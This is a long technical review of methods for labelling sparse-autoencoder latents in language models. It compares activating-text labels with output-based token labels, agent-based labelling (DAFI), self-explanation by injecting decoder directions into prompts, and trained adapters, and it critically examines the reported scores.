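| Gemma 2 2B, residual | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 53.1 |
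| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 29.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

Labels from activating text score higher than token-based labels in every row of the table. For Gemma's residual latents, labels from the two token lists together come within 3.5 points, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this figure as a sign that the token-based methods, which need less compute, can often replace activating text. But this is the smallest gap in the table, and the others range from 9 to 34 points. Token-based labels do worst on MLP latents. For GPT-2's MLP latents, sentences written from a token-based label activated the latent more than unrelated sentences did only about 7% of the time, so most of these latents probably did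 not activate on either set.

A likely reason is that a residual latent often writes much the same thing as it detects. A feed-forward layer responds to one pattern by writing another, so the tokens an MLP latent promotes may be a poor guide to the text that activates it.

### Scores for effects

On the output score, random guessing would get 33.3%.

| Latents | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Token change | Both token lists |
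|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 40.9 |

The token-based labels are clearly better for Gemma. For Llama's residual latents, activating text scores more than seven points higher than vocabulary projection and about the same as token change. For GPT-2's residual latents, all four scores are within two points of one another. For Llama's MLP latents, token change leads by 3.5 points, but the intervals overlap. For GPT-2's MLP latents, the two token lists together lead by seven points, but the activating-text labels are at chance and the best score is only 41%.

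Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise these results more favorably, writing that the token methods beat activating text on the output score "across all models and feature types", often by large margins of up to 15–30%. If those are percentage points, gaps that large appear only in the input scores, where activating text scores higher. The biggest output gain for a single token method is 7.3 points among the latents and 8.9 among the Llama neurons. It isn't clear why Gemma differs from the other two models. Tied embeddings can't fully explain it, because GPT-2 has them too.

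The researchers also had six graduate students rate labels for 100 latents. The students preferred activating-text labels for describing what triggers a latent and vocabulary-projection labels for describing its effects. The preference on effects was weaker than the researchers had expected, and they suggest that people find it hard to spot subtle changes across many steered texts. They also note that the students checked the activating-text labels against the same data used to produce them, which probably helped those labels. All 100 latents came from Gemma 2 2B, so the ratings don't show whether the same preferences hold for Llama or GPT-2.

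### Why combining the evidence helps

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the evidence in two ways. In the raw version, the explainer receives the activating sentences and the token lists under separate headings, and writes one or two sentences on what triggers the latent and what it does. The joined version lists the three finished labels one after another. They also had a language model summarise the three labels, but the summaries scored worse in every test.

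The table compares both versions, using all three methods, with the best single method for each score.

| Latents | Input: best single | Input: raw | Input: joined | Output: best single | Output: raw | Output: joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual | 56.6 | 66.6 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 55.7 | 31.6 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual | 30.3 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
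| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 56.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 50.2 | 24.4 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 37.2 |

Raw evidence raises the input score in every row, by 5 to 16 points. This is the most consistent benefit in the experiment, and it's a little surprising, since the added tokens are evidence about the output. Five sentences can fit several descriptions, and the promoted tokens may help the explainer choose the right one. But the prompt also changed, from Neuronpedia's for the activating-text labels to a new one for the combined labels. The new prompt allows up to two sentences, which gives the sentence writer more words to work with. Running it on the activating sentences alone would show how much of the gain comes from the tokens.

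The output gains are less consistent, and for Gemma's residual latents little of the gain comes from the activating text. The two token lists together score 63.0%, and adding activating sentences raises this only to 64.9%. The two lists for a latent tend to share their meaningful tokens and differ in their noise, so an explainer given both can probably separate the meaningful tokens from the noise more easily. Some other combinations are harder to explain. Adding activating sentences to vocabulary projection lowers Gemma's residual score from 56.5% to 52.0%, but adding them to token change raises it from 54.9% to 61.9%. The researchers acknowledge that the combined labels are sensitive to the choice of prompt.

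A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, reports that the combination beats every individual method on both scores. For the raw version of the combination, this is true of both groups of Gemma latents and of GPT-2's residual latents. In the other three rows, it beats every individual method on triggers but scores slightly below the best one on effects.

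Joined labels usually do best on the output score, but on triggers for MLP latents they score 15 to 19 points below labels from activating text alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues guess that length explains this, because long labels help the sentence writer and concise ones help the judge. That explanation fits the results poorly, because a joined label consists of three full labels and should be longer than a label from activating text alone.

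A better explanation may be that the sentence writer and the judge use the three parts differently. For example, the activating-text label for an MLP latent in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B is "References to political events and milestones", while both token methods produced longer labels about weeks, weekends and other periods of time. Given all three, a sentence writer might produce five sentences about weekend plans, none of which activates the latent. But the two token labels help the judge for the output score, because they supply the words it looks for in the steered texts. In the raw version, the explainer can identify which evidence concerns the trigger and state the trigger clearly, but it has to compress the promoted tokens into a few words.

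### Four relations between the labels

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B, half residual and half MLP. They used vocabulary projection to produce the output-based labels and considered labels that had passed both tests. The labels in the table are shortened.

| Relation | Share | Activating-text label | Vocabulary projection label |
|---|---|---|---|
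| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, particularly horror, drama and fantasy | Storytelling genres, with a focus on drama, horror and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable locations, organizations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

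In a composition, the labels describe different aspects of the latent that make sense together, as with the layer-19 latent above. According to the blog version, the tokens that activate it most include "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and the tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year". So the latent seems to help the model follow the name of an event with a time, as in "election year" or "inauguration day". The activating-text label is also too narrow, since the activating tokens include "funeral", which isn't a political event.

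In an abstraction, the promoted tokens represent a broader concept than the activating text does. The bird example is not very convincing, because birdwatching is if anything narrower than bird species and wildlife, and another reader might have called the two labels similar. The example of different labels is also doubtful. For the same latent, token change produced a label about variations of the word "general", along with insight and observation. The explainer may have arrived at the theme of self-reflection by overinterpreting a list of related word forms.

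The percentages apply only to labels that passed both tests. Unrelated pairs are probably more common among all latents, because a bad label will usually have nothing in common with the other label in its pair. Even in this favourable sample, at least 36% of the activating-text labels leave out something important about the output (the 23% in compositions and the 13% with no clear link).

### An audit of 50 automatic labels

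In their LessWrong post on hand-written labels, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked how often the standard pipeline misses a latent's effect. They took the first 50 latents of a layer-20 residual dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and compared Delphi's label for each with one written by a person. A good label had to cover most of the latent's activations, work for edge cases, have a clear scope, mention any clear effect on the output, and fit into one or two sentences.

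Nineteen of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described patterns in the text, although their latents seemed to be about predicting the next token. Two were factually wrong, including one that described tokens ending in "u" as "short substrings", and three were unclear or too long. One of the long ones used 89 words for a pattern that a person described in 14.

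Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of latents are of this output type. The estimate is based on only seven cases in 50, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 26%, and it comes from one late layer, where decoder directions are easiest to read as tokens. It is well below the 36% from the manual sorting because it uses a stricter standard, counting a latent only if the output explains it better than the activating text does. The election latent might not meet that standard.

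The usual scores don't reveal these errors. A researcher labeled latent 11 as anticipating a next token related to applications, and this label got a detection score of 55%. Delphi's label described the preceding text and scored 85.5%. Selecting labels by detection score would have kept Delphi's label, even though it misses the latent's role.

The only automated methods Parkhamchuk and Payne tested were Delphi and their own agent. They write that all current automated methods get output-type latents wrong, but they didn't test labels from vocabulary projection or token change. Their agent could look up promoted tokens and steer the model, but it rarely did because the results didn't improve the detection and fuzzing scores that were its target.

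### An agent that labels both ends

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent whose scores do depend on the output. DAFI writes separate descriptions of what activates a latent, what the latent promotes, and how the two are connected. In the paper's example, a latent fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so its function is to turn cat-related text towards affectionate language. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the descriptions, tests them, and revises whichever part fails, for up to ten rounds.

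The tests differ from those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, so the numbers aren't comparable. For the input score, a language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and near misses that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. The near misses make this test much harder than one with unrelated sentences. For the "stop" latent, the label "the word 'stop'" would lose points on a prompt such as "the next bus stop".

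For the output score, the agent amplifies the latent in text that activates it and records the change in each token's score. A judge then decides which promoted and suppressed tokens fit the label. With $\Delta_t$ for the change in token $t$, the score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{promoted, fit}} \Delta_t \;-\; \sum_{\text{suppressed, fit}} |\Delta_t|}{\sum_{\text{promoted}} \Delta_t}$$

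Suppose "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "soon" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1.5. The label "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. The label "adjectives for animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58. A label that covers both promoted and suppressed tokens therefore rightly scores lower.

On 100 residual latents of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for token change. DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that describes only triggers. Token change's output score ranged from 10.8% in layer 0 to 46.1% in layer 24, while DAFI's stayed between 62% and 73% at all five layers tested.

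The comparison with token change favors DAFI, because DAFI revises its labels until they pass the same tests on which Liu and colleagues then grade it, while token change gets a single attempt. On a larger set of 250 latents, DAFI's first attempts scored 32.5% on output, not far above token change, and rose to 69.5% after revision. Token change is also at a disadvantage because it averages over random text, while the score measures the effect where the latent is active. DAFI's lead mostly shows the value of repeated testing, for which it uses about 157 times as many language-model tokens per latent.

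After revision, 200 of the 250 latents passed all three tests, up from 20. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 87.1% of the pass decisions on output and 80.4% of those on the connection between the two ends. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one lenient judge, although both judges worked from the same evidence. Two of the researchers also rated 40 latents without seeing the scores. On the connection, one researcher agreed with the judge for 38 latents and the other for 37.

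Liu and colleagues then classified the 215 latents whose input and output labels had both passed. They found the same concept in both labels for 29.3%. One of these latents fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". For 63.7%, the concepts were different but connected. For example, one latent fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The remaining 7% had no established connection between the two concepts. One of these, in layer 0, fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

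So more than 70% of these latents have different concepts in their activating text and their promoted tokens, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar labels for 41% of theirs. Much of the gap could come from how strictly each group defined a match. Liu and colleagues don't count a shared topic as the same concept, so by their standard tourism and holiday destinations are different concepts. Their two human raters agreed on the category for only 70% of latents. The share of latents with no connection between the two concepts may also be too low, since the agent kept revising its explanation of a latent until a judge found the connection convincing.

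DAFI can also look for triggers without a corpus. It places each of about 256,000 vocabulary tokens after the marker that begins a text and records which ones activate the latent. When the agent started from this evidence instead of Neuronpedia's passages, its final input score was 88.5%, only 2.9 points lower than with the passages. For one latent in layer 18, Neuronpedia's 45 examples were mostly the word "the". The scan found "Nel", "Nella" and "InThe", and the agent's final explanation was Italian words for "in the". Another latent in that layer didn't respond to any token on its own, but when the agent put "Despite" first, 39 tokens activated it, including "flawless" and "manageable".

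Labels for both ends can also help researchers choose latents for steering. Liu and colleagues took 500 concept-latent pairs from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and had a language model use DAFI's labels and scores to pick the latents likely to steer well. They plotted the steering score against the share of latents kept. The area under this curve was 23.2% larger than without selection, and 30.5% larger than with an existing filter that uses only a latent's measured effect on the output. That filter had worked well in earlier tests on the larger Gemma 2 9B, with a different judge and different steering strengths.

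## How can a model describe a vector placed in its own prompt?

The simplest form of self-explanation inserts a latent's decoder direction into a prompt for the model the latent comes from, with no extra training. This works for many latents, but the explanation depends heavily on the length of the inserted vector, and the model writes a fluent definition even when it has extracted no information from the vector.

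### Patchscopes and SelfIE

The idea comes from two methods, both from early 2024, for describing whole activation vectors. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs a model on one prompt, copies the residual stream vector at a chosen token and layer, and pastes it over the vector of a placeholder in a second prompt. The second prompt asks whatever the researcher wants to know about the vector. For example, "Tell me facts about X" tests whether the vector identifies a particular person or place. The model isn't given the first prompt during the second run, so anything it writes about that prompt has to come from the copied vector.

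In one example, researchers took the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B and had the same model describe each one. It described the vectors from layers 1 and 2 as a country in the United Kingdom, the one from layer 4 as a title for queens, and the one from layer 6 as Diana herself. The model seems to build up the meaning of a name over its first few layers, which matters later for the choice of scale.

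Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, ask the model to summarise or repeat a message, and the inserted vector takes the place of the message. They also address a problem that affects every generated description. A language model continues its own text, so a description can run on past anything the vector contains. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may hold only "Mount Everest". Their relevancy score for each token $t_i$ of the description is the difference the vector makes to its probability:

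$$P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}, \text{vector}) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})$$

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.6 with the vector and almost zero without it. Its score is then about 0.6. "Attraction" might have a probability of 0.7 after "popular tourist" with or without the vector, so its score is zero.

### Self-explanation of a latent

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to decoder directions, mainly on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They didn't need a first prompt, because the vector comes straight from the autoencoder's weights. The user's message asks for the meaning of the word "X". The experimenters also write the start of the model's reply, `The meaning of the word "X" is "`, which makes the model very likely to continue with a definition.

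When the model runs on this prompt, the experimenters replace the residual stream at each "X" after layer 2 with the decoder direction of latent $i$, multiplied by an injection scale $s$:

$$h_X^{(2)} \leftarrow s\,w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

The remaining layers run as usual, and the model completes the sentence. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that inserting the vector at layer 0, in place of the token's embedding, also works.

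We can reasonably expect the model to treat such a vector as a word, because attention heads at later positions copy an ordinary word's meaning from the residual stream at that word's position. If the vector there points in the direction the model uses for cute things, the heads should copy roughly what they would have copied from the word "cute". Chen and colleagues also hypothesize that the layers share one representation, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If so, a vector taken from a middle layer would still be readable in the early layers.

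None of this is guaranteed. The layers just above the insertion point normally receive something close to a token embedding, and a direction from layer 6 or 12 may look quite different. It is also a single direction, whereas the residual stream at a real word is a sum of many. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion can add information of their own. A correct description therefore shows that the model can get from the vector to the answer, but doesn't prove that the vector contains the answer.

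Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that this caveat matters in practice. They asked factual questions about token vectors, such as the currency of a country, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the model under study and the model that answers. Patchscopes got 38% right on average, while the same model got 64% when it received the original text and no vector. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared for any of the layers at which they inserted the vector, so even the 38% is generous. With one source layer and one insertion layer, accuracy ranged from 4% to 22% across the six tasks. In further tests with two models that knew different facts, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew.

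These experiments concern token vectors, and part of the problem does not apply to latents. A decoder direction has no source text to leak, and self-explanation uses one model instead of two. But a model given only a faint hint of a topic can still fill in the rest from general knowledge.

### Why the scale matters

In practice, most problems come from the injection scale. If it is too low, the model gives contradictory definitions at neighbouring scales, and if it is too high, the definitions become generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The range that works between these extremes differs from latent to latent.

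It's a little odd that length matters at all, since each layer normalises the residual stream before using it. The first layer after the insertion gets the same input at every scale. The difference appears later, because the layers add their own writes at the position of "X". If $u$ is the sum of those writes and $r(\cdot)$ is the root mean square, the next layer receives (up to a fixed gain on each coordinate)

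$$\frac{s\,w_i^{\text{dec}} + u}{r(s\,w_i^{\text{dec}} + u)}$$

Suppose the decoder direction has length 1 and $u$ has length 20 and is perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity between the sum of $u$ and the scaled direction, and the decoder direction itself, is then 0.24 at a scale of 5, 0.89 at 40 and 0.995 at 200. At 5, the later layers mostly receive what the earlier layers wrote, which depends on the rest of the prompt. At 200, they receive almost only the raw direction, so the processing that normally turns a token into a full meaning, as with Diana, has hardly any effect. This would explain both kinds of failure, but it is an inference from the architecture. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest only that the signal may be too weak for the model to detect at low scales.

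### Choosing a scale automatically

A person can read the definitions generated at every scale and judge which scales give sensible ones, but can't do this for thousands of latents. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried two measurements that need no activating text. The first, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the decoder direction and the residual stream on the last token of the prompt, taken at layer 16, near the top of the model. The model generates its answer from that position, so if it has detected the latent, the residual stream there should contain some trace of the direction.

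Self-similarity alone is a poor way to choose the scale because it keeps rising after the definitions have become generic. It is more useful for finding failures, since a latent whose self-similarity stays low at every scale is usually hard to explain. Kharlapenko and colleagues write that a value above about 0.01 generally goes with a successful explanation. But roughly a third of random pairs of directions would pass that threshold, because Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and the cosine similarity of two random directions in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.022. This comparison is approximate because activations in a real model aren't spread evenly in all directions, but the threshold alone can't rule out much. It also has to be set separately for each layer.

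The second measurement is the entropy of the first token of the answer:

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log p(t)$$

The first token's entropy is low when the model is confident about how the definition begins. A distribution with 90% on one token and 10% on another has an entropy of 0.33, while an even spread over eight tokens has 2.08. Entropy tends to grow at high scales, where the model loses the latent's meaning. It often has a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, frequently where the best definitions are. But entropy is usually lowest overall at a smaller scale, sometimes at zero, where the model has no latent to describe, so a confident first token can be just the model's default.

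The two measurements fail at opposite ends, so Kharlapenko and colleagues normalise both and take a weighted difference:

$$\text{composite}(s) = \alpha \cdot \text{self-similarity}(s) - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{entropy}(s)$$

Some invented numbers, with $\alpha = 0.5$, show how this can pick a scale that neither measurement would pick alone:

| Scale | Self-similarity | Entropy | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
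| 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Selecting the scale by self-similarity alone would give 150, and selecting it by entropy alone would give 10. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that the composite ranks the best scale in its top three far more often than either measurement alone, though they give no figure and did little to tune $\alpha$. In the comments on *Self-explaining SAE features*, they acknowledge that the composite can fail because of random spikes, self-similarity that rises gradually at large scales, or entropy that peaks early. High self-similarity also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, since a latent related to "Sara" and "trace" has high self-similarity but the model never explains it correctly.

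One reader suggested skipping the search and matching the inserted vector's length to the average length of the other token vectors in the prompt. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* (2024), by the blogger mwatkins, uses a similar idea. It overwrites the embedding of a rarely used token in Gemma 2B and prompts the model for a typical definition of this "ghost token". The new embedding is the average token embedding plus the scaled vector, and mwatkins got no useful results without adding the average. The default scale is 3.8, about the distance of an ordinary token embedding from the average. The definitions were strikingly good for a latent about mental images and insights, but had only limited relevance for one about brief remarks. Some latents needed a larger scale for no clear reason, so a typical length is a sensible starting point but probably not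 a full solution.

### Agreement with existing labels

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested self-explanation on half of the latents in a layer-6 dictionary for Gemma 2B, using Neuronpedia's labels as the reference. They generated 32 explanations for each latent, at scales from 0 to 200, and removed latents whose self-similarity stayed low. They then used Llama 70B to judge whether the explanations agreed with the reference label. Agreement was about 51% with all 32 explanations and about 54% with the top three by composite score.

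Strangely, three explanations did better than the 32 they came from. If one match anywhere in the list were enough, the shorter list could not do better. The judge probably missed matches among the bad explanations in the longer list, which would make 51% an underestimate.

The manual check supports this. Kharlapenko and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the latents for which the judge had found no agreement among the 32 explanations, and rated both labels themselves. They did this twice, first crediting self-explanation for conveying a concept's broader meaning, then applying a stricter standard.

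| Verdict | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the activating-text label is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both are correct, but the right self-explanation isn't in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are incorrect | 15 | 15 |
| The latent is difficult to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Both labels were correct for 35 latents under the lenient rule and 39 under the strict one, so the judge wrongly counted well over a third of these cases against self-explanation. If the same holds for all the disagreements, the 51% figure should be closer to 70%.

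The comparison between the methods is much less clear. When correct answers outside the top three are counted, self-explanation was right for 68 latents and activating text for 44 under the lenient rule. Under the strict rule, the totals were 59 and 60. Most of the change came from the activating-text labels, which gained 16 correct verdicts under a rule meant to be harder on self-explanation. This may be because a label such as "the word 'compile'" looks too narrow to raters judging the broad concept but exactly right to those judging the trigger. Self-explanation's lead therefore depends on what raters take a latent's meaning to be.

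The sample also contains only disagreements, so the counts don't measure either method's accuracy on latents in general. Where the two labels agree, both are probably right more often. The Neuronpedia labels were also a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few top-activating examples. The raters had developed the self-explanation method themselves. In the comments, they call their judgement a "potentially very inaccurate" proxy for accuracy, although they checked examples at several levels of activation. They aren't confident that anyone should prefer self-explanation to activating text, but they think the two make different mistakes and that reading both can help.

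Later results are less favourable. Pepper and colleagues scored untrained self-explanation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against existing labels for two dictionaries, Llama Scope and one from the interpretability company Goodfire.

| Dictionary and score | Self-explanation | Existing label | Existing label and five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, generation hit rate | 30.1% | 36.6% | 41.1% |
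| Llama Scope, coverage | 48.8% | 65.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama Scope, detection (F1) | 0.577 | 0.722 | 0.712 |
| Goodfire, generation hit rate | 36.4% | 50.8% | 56.1% |
| Goodfire, coverage | 69.1% | 87.2% | 89.5% |

Self-explanation does worse in every comparison, even though it had a lot of help in the test. The model wrote six descriptions of each latent, one at each of six scales. For the hit rate and the detection score, a first round of scoring picked the best description and a second round produced the reported figure. The last column is the fairest comparison because it also uses six different candidates. Testing descriptions against the latent should be a better way to choose one than self-similarity or entropy, so poor selection probably doesn't explain the gap. Pepper and colleagues also found that many latents got a working description at only some of the six scales, and that their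 trained adapters reduced this problem.

### Meaning in place of the trigger

Latent 14054 in the layer-6 dictionary fires only on words that begin with "Char". When asked for its meaning, Gemma 2B sometimes defined it as a gift, apparently from "charity", or as something beautiful, pleasant or charming. Each definition fits some word that activates the latent, but nobody could work out from these definitions that it responds to the letters "Char". The "compile" latent fires most strongly on that exact word and weakly on a few synonyms. The model had a milder version of the same problem with this latent, describing the general idea without naming the word.

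The prompt is part of the problem because it calls for a meaning, and a string of letters doesn't have one. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt, with instructions to repeat "X" four times exactly as written. The reply already contains the first three copies, each with the latent's vector in place of "X", and the model generates the fourth. This recovers the "Char" string to some extent. Failures are also easier to spot, because when it fails the model usually produces a blank or the word "repeat", probably copied from the instructions. Latents with low self-similarity tend to fail with both prompts.

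In a comment on the post, Nguyen traced part of the problem to the placeholder. He first cut the prompt to little more than "X" in quotation marks, because changing the surrounding words had slightly changed the explanations. At high scales the definitions then shifted towards letters and characters, and he realised that the model was describing the letter X. When a vector is inserted after layer 2, the first layers still process the real token, and later positions can pick up information about it there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspected the same kind of contamination in their own experiments.

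Nguyen replaced "X" with Gemma's special token for unreadable text, which should carry as little meaning as possible. He reports that the model then wrote the exact string "char" about 80% of the time. The accompanying definitions were still mostly invented, such as a small piece of metal, a sheet of felt, and an informal word for an odd or charming person. The fix therefore reveals the trigger, but readers have to know to ignore the definitions. Inserting the vector at layer 0 is a cleaner solution because, as Pepper and colleagues note, no layer then processes the original placeholder, so it doesn't matter which token it was.

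Nguyen also had trouble reproducing some of the published examples for more abstract latents. A latent that was supposed to represent opposites produced references to the People's Republic of China, even with the original code. He suspected a mix-up over which model the example came from.

His most reliable prompt went back to using activating text. He took five to ten passages that activate a latent, replaced the activating word in each with the special token carrying the latent's vector, and asked for an explanation. For "compile", the model named the word every time at scales from 10 to 100, a far wider range than before. However, a language model can often guess a missing word from context, and he reports no run without the vector.

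### Describing a latent from a blank image

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) adapts self-explanation to models that take images. In these models, a vision encoder turns patches of an image into vectors, and a language model reads those vectors along with the text prompt. The researchers trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. To label a latent, they gave the encoder a plain white image and added the latent's scaled decoder direction at every patch position, at the layer the latent comes from. They then asked the model to describe, in one sentence, the element highlighted in the image.

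This avoids some of the weaknesses of the text version. The vector goes in at its own layer, and the language model was trained extensively to describe the encoder's output. The researchers also chose the scale on a validation set of 500 latents instead of searching for a separate scale for each latent.

The researchers compared the labels with labels that the same model wrote from the five images that activate each latent most. In one version of these images, masks covered the patches where the latent was inactive, and in the other, a heatmap marked the active patches. For one test, an image generator drew pictures from each label, and the researchers measured how often such a picture activates the latent more than a random photograph does (chance is 0.5). In the columns that combine both kinds of evidence, the model saw the five images while the researchers steered the encoder with the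 latent.

| Dictionary | Steering | Images, masks | Images, heatmaps | Both, masks | Both, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.810 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.833 |

Steering alone comes last in every row, and steering combined with images beats the same images without steering. The supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* includes a control on 1,000 latents of Gemma's middle layer, which shows that the labels depend on the particular latent. The correct direction scored 0.69, compared with 0.44 for random vectors of the same length and 0.45 for directions belonging to other latents.

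Steering looks better on a second measure, the overlap between the region of an image that a label describes and the region where the latent is active. It scores 0.211 in Gemma's middle layer, level with masked images, and in the later layer it beats every other method, including the combination. But random vectors score 0.149, so even the region described by a meaningless label overlaps a fair amount with the active region, and the measure's useful range is narrow.

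Steering's clearest advantage is in labeling latents that respond to backgrounds. If a latent responds to branches, many of its top images will show a bird on one, and the label may describe the bird instead. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents with the largest difference in overlap between the two methods. For 125 of them in each model, labels from heatmap images named an animal where steering had described a background. With masked images the number fell to 23 for Gemma and 19 for InternVL3, so hiding the rest of the picture prevents most of these mistakes without any steering. Because the 300 latents were selected for their extreme differences, these counts are weak evidence of how common the error is across a dictionary.

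The two kinds of label can also be used to check each other. Image-based labels scored better on most measures the more closely they resembled the steering label for the same latent. Such checking may be the best use for an untrained method that is right fairly often and makes different errors from the standard one.

Steering labels improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, and Ferrando and colleagues expect the trend to continue. A result in their supplement gives some reason for caution. When shown the white image without steering, the two smaller models correctly described a blank white space, but the 27-billion-parameter model, which wrote the labels for the main experiments on Gemma, described a stylised bird in flight.

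## Can a small trained adapter make self-explanation reliable?

An adapter makes self-explanation much better, but not yet reliable. It is a small trained map that changes a latent's decoder direction before the model receives it, and the model stays the same. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on decoder directions paired with existing labels. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the new labels were better than the training labels. On smaller models they were only slightly better than a fair baseline, or no better, and in one dictionary nearly a third of latents got no working description at any of six scales.

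### From one parameter to 17 million

The prompt is much the same as in untrained self-explanation, and the vector goes in at layer 0. The adapter changes that vector from the scaled decoder direction to $f(v)$, where $v$ is the decoder direction rescaled to length 1. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of $f$ on Llama Scope, a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

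| Form | $f(v)$ | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | $v$ | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scale only | $\alpha v$ | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scale and bias | $\alpha v + b$ | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| Scale, bias and low-rank term | $\alpha v + ABv + b$ | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Low-rank term and bias | $ABv + b$ | 528,000 | 1.646 |
| Full matrix and bias | $Wv + b$ | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

Here $\alpha$ is a single number, $b$ is a bias vector, and $W$ is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. $A$ has 64 columns and $B$ has 64 rows, so their product can respond to at most 64 independent directions in $v$.

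For a label with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises the usual language-model loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\big(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, f(v),\, y_{<t}\big)$$

The gradient passes back through the frozen model but updates only the adapter. Each label ends with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn token, so the adapter also learns to make the model stop after one description.

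$e^{-L}$ is the typical probability the model gives to the next token of the label. On held-out latents it is 0.8% without an adapter, 17% with a scale and a bias, and 20% with the best form of adapter. Learning a scale alone barely changes this probability. This fits what Kharlapenko and colleagues found about scale, since no single scale can suit all latents if the best value differs from latent to latent.

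The $\alpha v$ term matters most when the adapter's other term has very low rank. At rank 4, the loss is 1.69 with $\alpha v$ and 2.00 without it. Without $\alpha v$, a rank-4 adapter keeps only four dimensions of information about the decoder direction, which usually isn't enough to capture a latent's meaning.

### Why the full matrix overfits

The full-matrix adapter reached a loss of 0.64 on the latents it trained on but 1.74 on new ones, so it had largely memorised its training labels. Even if stopped after one pass through the data, it would have done worse than the adapter with scale, bias and low-rank terms. Its validation loss at that point was 1.69, compared with 1.66 for the other adapter, which reached 1.62 by the third pass.

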